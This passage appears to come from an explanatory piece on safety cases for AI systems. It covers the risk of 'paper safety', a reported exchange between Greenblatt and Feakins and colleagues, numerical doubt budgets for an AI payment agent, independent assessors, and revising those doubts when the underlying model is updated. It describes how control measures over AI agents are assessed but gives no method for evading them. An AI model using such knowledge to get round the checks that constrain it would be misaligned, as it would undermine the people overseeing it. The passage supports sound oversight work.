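A safety case may also become a form-filling exercise, which safety engineers call "paper safety". According to Feakins and colleagues, Greenblatt argues that safety cases for AI harm people's reasoning, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case is a way of collecting evidence. Form-filling and bad reasoning are also risks with a numerical budget. Assessors who need a total below 5 percent can easily persuade themselves that the doubt about coverage is 1 percent rather than 2, so the figures should come from people who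 don't need the agent to be approved.

The figures also need regular revision. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* notes that the company using an AI system often does not control updates to the model inside it. An update to the payment agent's model leaves the payment service's code unchanged, so the doubt about enforcement can stay at 0.1 percent. But the company should review its doubts about coverage and independence before it lets a more capable model make payments.
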